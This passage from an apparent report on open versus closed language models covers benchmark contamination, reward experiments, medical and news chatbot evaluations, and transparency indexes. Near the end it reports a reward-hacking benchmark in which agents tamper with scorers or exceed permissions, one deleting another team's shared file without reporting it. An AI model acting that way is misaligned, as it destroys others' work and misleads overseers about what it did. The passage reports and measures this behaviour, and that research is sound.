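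The search also found plain copies of test questions. At least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, were in the data for one stage of Olmo 3's post-training, even though Ai2 had reported scores on ZebraLogic and had tried to remove test questions. Outsiders found the error and traced it to a particular dataset, and Ai2 has since corrected it. In Qwen's case, outsiders could only infer that something similar had happened.

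To measure how much equivalent examples raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second run, they replaced 500 of these with reworded versions of 125 questions from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form. They then tested the models on 125 MuSR questions that neither run had included. Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher after training with the reworded questions. Part of this gap arose because its score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during the ordinary run.

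So training on some of a benchmark's questions can raise a model's score on others it has never seen in any wording. A separate experiment suggests that these gains may not extend to similar benchmarks. Training on MuSR questions raised Olmo 3's accuracy on unseen ones from 66% to between 86% and 88%, but its score on a similar benchmark of detective stories stayed the same. This is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on the detective stories before the training. The gains from training on MBPP did carry over to a related benchmark. For MuSR, the researchers used the rate of contamination per question that they had found for MBPP, but this made one training example in twenty a disguised MuSR problem, which seems high for a real training set.

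### Saved checkpoints and repeated runs

Researchers can learn little from a finished model about when an ability appeared or whether it would appear again if the developers repeated the training. To find out, they need checkpoints and repeated runs. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used both in *Probe with Participation Trophies* to revisit the random-reward puzzle.

Researchers took checkpoints from different points in OLMo 2's development and trained each one further on newly generated arithmetic problems, giving some copies correct rewards and others random ones. A checkpoint from early in pre-training, after 34 billion tokens, gained almost nothing from either. One from the end of pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens, started at 2.5% accuracy and gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards, but only 4.3 from random ones. Ai2 then began mid-training, using a smaller selection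 of text that includes material aimed at particular tasks. The next checkpoint, 5 billion tokens into mid-training, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

That last average comes from eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5% and the other four far lower. A researcher who ran the experiment once would have had an even chance of missing the large gain, and one who ran it three times would have had a one-in-eight chance of missing it every time. The effect also varied during mid-training. Across twelve checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and was above 10 at only three of them. Differences in the number of runs and in the checkpoints used could explain some of the disagreement among the earlier studies.

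Mao and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' proposal that random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes in a stronger model because it writes fewer wrong answers. If this were the full explanation, two checkpoints trained on the same answers should improve equally. Mao and colleagues saved answers from the last pre-training checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint, assigned them random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on this same data, sixteen times each.

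| Source of the answers | Average gain, end of pre-training | Average gain, start of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Start of mid-training | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers. Something it had acquired from those 5 billion tokens made it respond differently. Researchers could not have established this by comparing finished models from different companies.

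The arithmetic problems were new, so copied test questions cannot explain the gains. Mao and colleagues conclude that contamination is not the whole explanation. However, a new problem can still closely resemble one in the training data, and Spiesberger and colleagues showed how much practice on similar problems can help. Such material would be most likely to appear during mid-training, and because Ai2 has published the data, someone could check for it.

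The experiments also show firms that adapt open models that a benchmark score is a poor guide to how a model will perform after they train it on their own examples. Two of the OLMo 2 checkpoints scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems, but after the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

Mao and colleagues repeated only the later training, since pre-training costs far more. EleutherAI's Pythia models are small enough to pre-train many times. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues trained five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, nine more times each, with different random starting weights and a different order of the data. Most runs developed in much the same way, but a few turned out very differently. Without repeated runs, a researcher comparing two models could mistake one of these exceptions for an effect of the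 training data.

### Inspecting models that need a data centre

Most of the open models in the CSET study have between 7 and 70 billion weights and run on one or a few specialised chips. Anyone may download the largest open-weight models, but few people can study their internal workings because the models need far more hardware than most universities own.

Shared facilities are meant to close this gap. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs large open-weight models on machines that many researchers use at once. A researcher uses NNsight, a free software library, to write a short program on an ordinary computer. The program specifies which internal states to read or change while the model processes a text, and the facility carries out these instructions and returns the results. For example, a researcher could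 replace the internal state that a model computes for "Rome" in one sentence with the one it computes for "Paris" in another, and see how the model's next words change.

Its European counterpart, eDIF, is at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany and uses the same library. Sixteen researchers tried it in a 2025 pilot, with models ranging from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1. The service was mostly stable, though internal states took a long time to download and some jobs stopped before finishing. Neither facility can help with questions about training data that a developer has not published.

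### Do findings from smaller models hold for the strongest ones?

The main objection to this research is that the models are too weak. Companies train their leading systems with more data, more computing power and undisclosed methods, so a result from a model with 7 billion weights may not apply to them. Miller and colleagues accept that researchers who study the behaviour of the most advanced models need closed ones.

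The objection is stronger for open data than for open weights. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed ones in December 2026. Fully open models are much smaller, and the strongest that Ai2 compared in late 2025 had 32 to 70 billion weights. Ai2 estimates that training its 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think would cost about $2.75 million at market prices, while a leading system costs hundreds of millions.

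Among models of similar size, the performance gap between those with published training data and those with only open weights is small. Olmo 3.1 Think, whose training data is public, scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, against 70.9% for the open-weight Qwen 3 32B. It scored lower on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, with 57.5% against 67.3%. A model with published training data can therefore perform well, but nobody has yet published the data behind a system as strong as the leading closed ones.

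There is good evidence that some findings do not transfer from one model to another. Llama and OLMo models of about the same size as Qwen did not respond to random rewards as Qwen did. The 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Math improved more slowly with random rewards than the larger version, and gained only 4.9 points on a second mathematics test. SmolLM2, a fully open model with 1.7 billion weights, gained substantially from correct rewards but little from random ones at any checkpoint that Mao and colleagues tried, so a researcher who had studied only SmolLM2 would have concluded that random rewards barely work.

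Other findings have held up better. In Olmo 3, as in OLMo 2, correct rewards began to work before random ones, although the large gains from random rewards came later in mid-training. Spiesberger and colleagues repeated their contamination experiment with two newer open-weight models from Alibaba. Training on reworded questions raised scores on unseen questions by 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B, close to the result for Olmo 3. However, all three models have between 7 and 9 billion weights, so the comparison covers different model families but not different sizes.

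Spiesberger and colleagues also reconstructed the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic had described for removing test questions from the training data of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and ran them on the equivalent examples from Olmo 3's data. For CodeForces, OpenAI's filter caught 6.5% of the examples and Anthropic's caught 0.8%. All the filters they tried together caught 10.9%. A filter that misses these examples in Olmo 3's data would also miss similar ones in Claude's.

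Outsiders cannot learn from Olmo whether Claude's data contains such examples or how much they raise its scores. Spiesberger and colleagues expect the problem to be worse at the leading companies, which train on more text and often have models rewrite it in many versions. The researchers cannot measure this, but the companies could. The search code is public, and converting 260 GB of text for it took about two days on eight chips.

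## What do other disciplines add?

Ideas from psychology, and work by doctors, journalists, lawyers and linguists, have changed what researchers find when they test language models and, in a few projects, how they build them. Machine-learning researchers could search Olmo 3's training data without help from other fields, but they are less able to judge whether a test of "reasoning" measures reasoning, or what a worried patient will do with a chatbot's answer.

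### Does a benchmark measure what its name promises?

Psychologists cannot observe a person's intelligence or personality directly, so they infer it from test answers. Since the 1950s they have used the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. AI researchers face the same problem when they test a model for "reasoning" or "harmlessness". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity.

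One of their examples is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems. It is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and a program marks an answer correct only if it matches the key exactly. Suppose such a problem asks how many rolls a baker has left after filling 37 trays with 24 rolls each and giving away 19. A model may miss the answer, 869, because it misread the problem or multiplied incorrectly, and its score is the same either way. It may also get the answer right because it saw the problem in training.

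Bean and colleagues suggest that the model could write "37 × 24 − 19" and let the scoring program calculate the answer, which would remove arithmetic from the test. They also want some questions kept secret, because models do markedly worse on newly written problems that resemble GSM8K's. They still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. It is weaker evidence of "logical reasoning", which GSM8K's makers also mention.

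Most of the benchmarks in the review had at least one weakness of this sort:

| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No complete real-world task | More than 90% |
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 84.0% |
| No comparison with human performance | 67.6% |
| No evidence that the benchmark is valid | 46.6% |
| Questions chosen at least partly because they were easy to get | At least 27.0% |
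| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| A definition, but a contested one | 47.8% of those with a definition |

These shares are approximate. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Researchers can sometimes borrow a method from another field without recruiting its practitioners. The prime-number test that seemed to show GPT-4 getting worse had low construct validity, because it measured only how readily each version answered "yes". Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, noticed this without help from psychologists. The 29 reviewers of the 445 benchmarks were all experts in language processing or machine learning.

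### Patients who ask a chatbot

Medical tests of language models are harder to fix from inside the field because they leave out the patient. Andrew Bean of Oxford also led a study of this problem, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), whose authors included general practitioners. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and agreed on the right answers. The Oxford team then asked 1,298 members of the British public what might be wrong with the person in a scenario and what care that person needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

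The team randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups used a language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, typically a search engine.

Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

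Part of the loss came at the start of the conversation, when people left out important symptoms. More came at the end, because the models' answers included a relevant condition in most conversations but often listed wrong ones too, and users had no good way to choose between them. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice from a model to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

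The team also tried replacing the human participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, so a cheaper study using only simulated patients would have missed much of the problem.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The models in the Oxford study are now old. On 28 July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested three newer ones, chosen to resemble the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps. Physicians wrote the four cases, which began with vague messages and became more worrying later. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, the patient first said they were throwing up, perhaps from food poisoning. None of the models asked about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply, though the patient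 turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin dose.

A short instruction to ask questions before giving advice reduced the nine cases to zero. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply. The instruction seems to have changed the order of the conversation more than the quality of the questions. Four cases with one run of each are enough to show that a problem exists, but too few to estimate how common it is.

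Newer models are not consistently better at judging urgency. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* compared 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, with ten attempts at each. The most accurate model was o1-mini, at 74%. GPT-5 was the only model that ever missed an emergency, although only two of the cases were emergencies.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the product recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies tested. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but for a dangerous complication of diabetes it advised seeking care within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent when a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

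*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports lower failure rates on breathing-related questions. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8% of high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The cases differ too much to treat the drop from 52% to 8% as progress.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google (2025) attribute the Oxford result mainly to users' difficulty in supplying the necessary details, so they built a chatbot that asks for them. They had 130 people discuss their own health questions with both this chatbot and an ordinary Gemini model. Participants found the new chatbot more helpful and its questions more relevant, but the researchers did not check whether its answers were medically better.

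Users' opinions may be a poor substitute for that check. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google trial with 802 adults preparing for a doctor's appointment. The participants' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians'.

A much larger Google trial did measure accuracy. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers counted a list as correct if its first five entries included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a clinician. The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than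 the one led by the user.

Taking a history before naming a disease, as doctors do, clearly helped. Two of the interviewing versions asked the standard questions that doctors learn in training, and their combined accuracy was 77.5%. The two that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial supports the Oxford team's explanation but does not repeat its test. Breda and colleagues scored the list the chatbot produced, whereas the Oxford team scored what people concluded from the conversation. These results can differ because someone who receives a good list can still pick the wrong item.

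### Journalists as graders

Journalists have their own standards for a good answer. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with questions about the news. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages on accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the assistant separated fact from opinion.

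They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attribution in 31% of answers, while 20% had major inaccuracies. Some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing.

The journalists' expertise shows in the gap between 31% and 20%. A benchmark with an answer key would mark a correct statement as right even if the assistant attributed it to a broadcaster that never made it. That answer is unreliable for a reader who wants to check the claim and for the broadcaster named as its source.

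The broadcasters are not neutral judges, because assistants compete with them for readers. They also chose the questions and decided which problems counted as significant. They tested free versions of the products in May and June 2025, and the companies have since replaced many of the underlying models. The share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the BBC's part of the later study.

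### Building a model with linguists and lawyers

The BigScience project brought in other disciplines before it built its model. Over about a year in 2021 and 2022, more than a thousand volunteers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. They divided into working groups on subjects such as data, model design, evaluation, ethics and law. French research agencies provided computing time worth an estimated €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris.

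The linguistic work directly affected the model's training data. Developers often gather text in many languages with software that guesses the language of each web page, but this software makes many mistakes with less common languages. In BigScience, three or more people who knew a language could add it if they agreed to choose sources and guide the processing. Fluent speakers also helped set the filters that removed poor-quality text. The finished model covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Other groups wrote an ethical charter and a new kind of licence.

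BLOOM did not stay competitive for long. *BLOOM* (2022), its makers' own account, reports that it was roughly level with the original GPT-3 on a set of English tests and behind several newer models. One reason was that it was trained on too little text for its size. Training began on 11 March 2022, and later that month *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, from DeepMind, reported that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. It recommended about 20 tokens for each weight. BLOOM's makers extended the training slightly in response, but the model was still trained on only 366 billion tokens, or about two per weight. Much of the industry had made the same mistake, but a company could train a replacement within months, while BigScience had a single large grant of computing time and an end date.

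Apertus, the Swiss model, is run by a more permanent organisation. The universities and computing centre in charge of the project still have staff and a supercomputer available after each release. The first version came out in September 2025. Its larger model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per weight. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh.

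Legal concerns shaped Apertus, as linguistic concerns had shaped BLOOM. Many websites publish a file listing which pages automated programs may collect. If a site had refused AI collectors, the Apertus team also removed its pages from data collected before the refusal. The team reports that Apertus matches or exceeds some open-weight models of similar size on multilingual tests. Their legal caution therefore did not make the model useless, though it remains well behind the leading closed systems.

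### A call to involve people outside research

Krueger, Riedl and colleagues argue in *A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era* that combining academic disciplines is not enough. They want developers, regulators and the public to help choose the questions and judge the results. They analysed 34,459 articles on trust from the past three decades. In 98.7% of them, every author worked at a university or research institution. Only 0.8% had authors from both inside and outside such institutions.

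Krueger and colleagues conclude that almost 99% of the studies left out the views of developers, policymakers and the public. Their figures do not quite support this, because they are based on authors' employers. If university researchers interviewed a thousand patients, their article would still count as leaving patients out. The articles also cover trust of every kind, including trust between people, so they provide little information about AI research in particular.

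The article is more helpful on what trust in AI could mean. Roger Mayer, one of its authors, helped create the 1995 model of trust in organisations that many researchers now apply to AI. Of the model's three parts, the article treats ability, which includes reliability, as a property of the system. It attributes the other two, benevolence and integrity, to the system's design and regulation, which avoids crediting software with good will.

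Krueger and colleagues illustrate how such research might work by describing a project on self-driving taxis in which engineers, passengers and lawyers would define the problem together. The project is only a plan, so evidence that the results would be better has to come from projects that have tried something similar.

One is P&P Care, a health chatbot for Chinese communities with few doctors. Li, Li and colleagues developed it with 36 patients, carers and community health workers (*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, 2026). Trying it out with local people led to practical changes. In a Beijing pilot, 12 of 20 people preferred speaking to typing, so the team added speech recognition. In mountainous areas, poor connections meant that only 4 of 10 people could finish a consultation, so the team made parts of the chatbot work offline.

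A randomised trial with 2,113 people followed. Both groups used the same chatbot, and one group also watched short videos on how to use it. The people who watched the videos scored higher on awareness of their health needs, averaging 2.95 against 2.34. The trial is good evidence that the videos raised awareness, but it did not test whether collaborating with local people improved the chatbot. That would have required a comparison with a chatbot that engineers designed alone.

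### Slow studies and old models

Trials with people take time, and models change in the meantime. Li and colleagues began work in September 2024 with GPT-4o mini and published in January 2026. *MedRoundsQA* (September 2026) analyzes 943 failed medical consultations. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. The consultations came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the kinds of failure may still be useful, but the percentages are probably different for newer models.

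Companies face the same delay. Google's Fitbit trial ran from June 2025 to April 2026, and the results for its user-led version reflected the performance of Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Google had released newer models before those results appeared. Hua and colleagues published within about a month of running their tests, but with only four cases. Most of the delay comes from recruiting and following participants, regardless of who employs the researchers.

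A lack of technical depth is a more specific risk for mixed teams. Li and colleagues report that their chatbot invented nothing in a trial with 21,202 conversational turns. The chatbot used a small 2024 model, so this result more likely reflects a narrow definition of invention than a chatbot that never makes things up. Hua and colleagues disclose that they tested OpenAI's model under a name that points to whichever version the company currently offers, so nobody can now tell exactly which version they tested.

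Companies can also hire the same experts. Google worked with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, on *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). A hundred patients talked to a diagnostic chatbot before an urgent-care appointment. Human supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one. For the Fitbit trial, clinicians spent more than 250 hours assessing cases without knowing whether a list of diagnoses came from a chatbot or a colleague. A university hospital could supply the clinicians, but it would struggle to recruit almost 14,000 participants through an app they already used, as the trial did.

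A company that employs clinicians is still not an independent judge of its own products. Google's trials tested Google's own chatbots, and some of the main comparisons were between versions of them. The Oxford team asked whether people were better off with a chatbot than without one, and the answer was less favorable to companies that sell chatbots.

### Mixing disciplines is not the same as openness

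The Oxford team and the broadcasters relied on medical and editorial knowledge and the work of many people, and they did not need weights or training data. Two of the three models in the Oxford study, Llama 3 and Command R+, have downloadable weights, and people using them had the same kind of trouble as those using GPT-4o. A company could run either study privately on its own closed product.

Research can also be open without being especially interdisciplinary. TrustNLP, an annual workshop on trustworthy language processing, publishes its peer-reviewed papers for anyone to read. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews all 144 papers from the workshop's first six years. Eleven of the review's thirteen authors work at companies, mainly Amazon and Meta. Free access to the papers did not by itself lead researchers to cover trustworthiness more evenly.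 The workshop's papers deal much more often with truthfulness (38 papers) than with privacy (9), although privacy appears in all three lists of what trustworthiness includes.

Openness helps other people check what the specialists did. The Apertus team published its data pipeline, so a lawyer or programmer can examine how the team handled websites that refused data collection. With a closed model, they would have to rely on the company's account. Hua and colleagues published every transcript, so another doctor can dispute their counts. Krueger and colleagues call for wider collaboration but offer their data only on request.

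Interdisciplinary work can also conflict with openness. The lawyers and ethicists in BigScience thought that some uses of BLOOM, such as giving medical advice, would be irresponsible, so its licence forbids them. The Open Source Initiative does not accept licences that restrict what people may use software for, so by its standard these restrictions made BLOOM less open.

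## Are closed models more reliable, and what do their makers disclose?

The computing power and records of real use behind closed models should help make them reliable. Their makers also employ people to find faults, and can repair or withdraw a model that goes wrong. Most published comparisons favour closed models, but it is much less clear that being closed is the cause, and the companies disclose too little for outsiders to find out.

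### What closed development makes possible

The final training run can be a small part of what a model costs to build. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found only two companies that disclose the cost of building their main model. One is IBM, which spent $10 million on Granite 3 8B: $2 million on the final pre-training run, $4 million on processing data, $2 million on searching for good training settings, and $2 million on post-training and its experiments. A group that could afford only the final run would have had to guess the rest, such as which training settings work well. Granite is an open-weight model, but the makers of closed systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars can afford far more of these experiments.

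Records of real use are even harder for outsiders to obtain. Jacovi and colleagues regard them as the most realistic evidence about a model, and Wan and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing findings from a million consumer conversations with Claude. Companies can also train on these records, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. But the mismatch between patients' and clinicians' ratings in Google's appointment trial suggests that feedback is an imperfect guide to reliability.

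Safety staff do most of their work out of public view, but companies publish some of it. Only four of the 13 companies in the index tested their main model for risks before release and published the results with it. Of these, Anthropic and OpenAI have closed models, and IBM and AI21 Labs have open-weight ones. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards work. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the most influential open-weight developers, did neither.

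A company can repair a closed model for everyone at once, as Anthropic did after its routing faults in 2025. It can also switch the model off, whereas nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded. The company's control over the model also causes the versioning problem for researchers.

Closed products are also easier to deploy. Mozilla surveyed professional developers and found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. It attributes the difference to a lack of tools rather than to the models' ability. Only 17% of the developers asked about obstacles named poor performance, compared with 27% who named the cost of computing and 23% who named the difficulty of running the models. Closed services usually come with security audits and privacy terms already in place. Mozilla's finding is credible because it favors closed models even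 though Mozilla campaigns for open AI.

### A gap of about four months

Closed models are still the most capable, but not by much. The best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The gap in scores is about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Mozilla cites this figure in its September 2026 report and adds its own estimate, based on tests by the evaluation group METR. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla calculates that open-weight models reach a given length 4.4 months after closed ones. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so at any moment they can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^(4.4/5.5)) as long as open-weight models can.

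Mozilla concludes that open and closed models can both do jobs of up to eight hours. That overstates their reliability, because a model fails half the time on tasks at the limit of its range. Users who need 99 successes out of 100 would have to give it much shorter tasks, and the gap between open and closed models at that standard could be larger or smaller than four months.

Raschka instead measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, and it had reached 93 days by 3 December. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with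 unreleased models, in which case the true lag is longer.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Contamination could explain the difference if it inflated the scores of open-weight models more than those of closed ones. Another possible explanation is that the private benchmarks test different abilities.

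The gap between open and closed models varies widely by task, which an average lag in months doesn't show. In Mozilla's figures, which come mostly from the companies that sell the models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first for building websites and scored half a point below OpenAI's Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal. On professional tasks marked by experts, it was 92 points behind Claude Fable 5 on a scale used for chess ratings, which means the experts would prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time. The widest gap was in finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. That gap would matter far more than the average to a law firm searching thousands of pages of contracts.

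### Do closed models score higher for trustworthiness?

Several studies have compared the trustworthiness of closed and open-weight models, and the closed models have usually done better. In *TrustLLM* (January 2024), Sun and colleagues found that closed models generally did better, although a few open-weight models, notably Llama 2, came close. Closed models also did better in *MLA-Trust* (2025), which tested 13 agents that operate websites and phone apps. In *SciTrust 2.0* (2025), three general-purpose models from industry did better than four models built for science on truthfulness, resistance to attack, safety and ethics.

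None of these studies isolates the effect of keeping a model closed. The open-weight models in *TrustLLM* had between 6 billion and 70 billion parameters, most of them near the lower end, while the closed models included GPT-4, the strongest model of the time. Trustworthiness tended to rise with ability in that study, so the closed models would probably have done better even if their weights had been public. *SciTrust 2.0* compares general models with specialised ones, not open models with closed ones. The specialised models came from groups with less money for the later training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

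Researchers usually test closed models with safeguards such as product filters in place, and open-weight models without them. This raises the credit assignment problem again, because a difference in results could come from the model or from the safeguards. Researchers could find out how much the safeguards contribute by running an open-weight model behind a comparable filter.

If a company published the weights of a closed model, the model would give the same answers as before. Its reliability comes from its size, data and training, and from the software around it. Openness can affect these only indirectly, for example by changing who pays for the work or who finds the mistakes. A hospital choosing a product can buy whichever one does best in its tests, but a government deciding whether to favour closed development has to consider why closed models score higher. The reason may only be that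 richer companies tend to keep their models closed.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Closed models also differ greatly from one another. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. That benchmark covers 20 models and gives each model's average over 25 scenarios.

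Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that an agent cheats when it tampers with the program that scores it, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or does something it has no permission to do. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

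| Closed model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated the least, taking the first seven places. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds that two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more than open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, which were also among the worst. The best closed models cheated much less than those open-weight models.

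Google's three models are all closed, yet their rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Buyers can therefore infer very little about how a model will behave from knowing that it is closed or that Google made it.

Gray Swan keeps its questions private, so outsiders cannot check whether each scenario is a fair test of cheating. The results are still useful because most public information about model safety comes from the companies that make the models.

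### A hundred questions about disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three editions, the latest in December 2025. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its main model, and each "yes" earns a point. In the latest edition, 34 questions cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model's abilities, risks, release and other properties, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about problems.

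Two researchers separately scored each company on every question and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then sent the scores to the companies, which could correct them or disclose more. The companies' responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The scores measure how open each company is about its work, so IBM's 95 does not mean that Granite is more reliable than Claude or GPT.

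The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers rewrote most of the questions. Of the 100 in the latest edition, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Many were also stricter. A company could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

The group of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new, and none scored above 32. The nine companies that appear in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of about six points instead of 17. Even that smaller fall reflects both stricter questions and real changes in disclosure.

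Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 late, despite public commitments. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, became more transparent.

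Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 7 of the 23 companies approached (30%) agreed to write a report about themselves, down from 14 of 19 (74%). One refused because it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said it was too busy. The researchers compiled reports for six companies, including Anthropic, that had not written their own. Refusing probably lowers a company's score, since companies that take part can disclose new facts during the process.

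For anyone trying to judge reliability, the answers to particular questions are more useful than the totals:

| What the company discloses about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes | 13 |
| Results of tests of its abilities | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the ability tests | 2 |
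| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Detailed figures on how much people use it | 0 |

Companies readily publish the scores that help sell a model but rarely publish what a reader would need to check them, and none discloses how many of the test questions were in its model's training data. The index covers models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so some of these numbers may have changed.

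Open-weight developers averaged 50 points, against about 35 for the others, but most of that lead came from IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, less than the typical closed developer. Anyone can download these three companies' models and study how they behave, but the companies disclose little about how they trained them or what risks they looked for.

### Choosing which results to show

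Even a company that publishes many results can mislead by choosing which ones to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking that companies often quote in their marketing.

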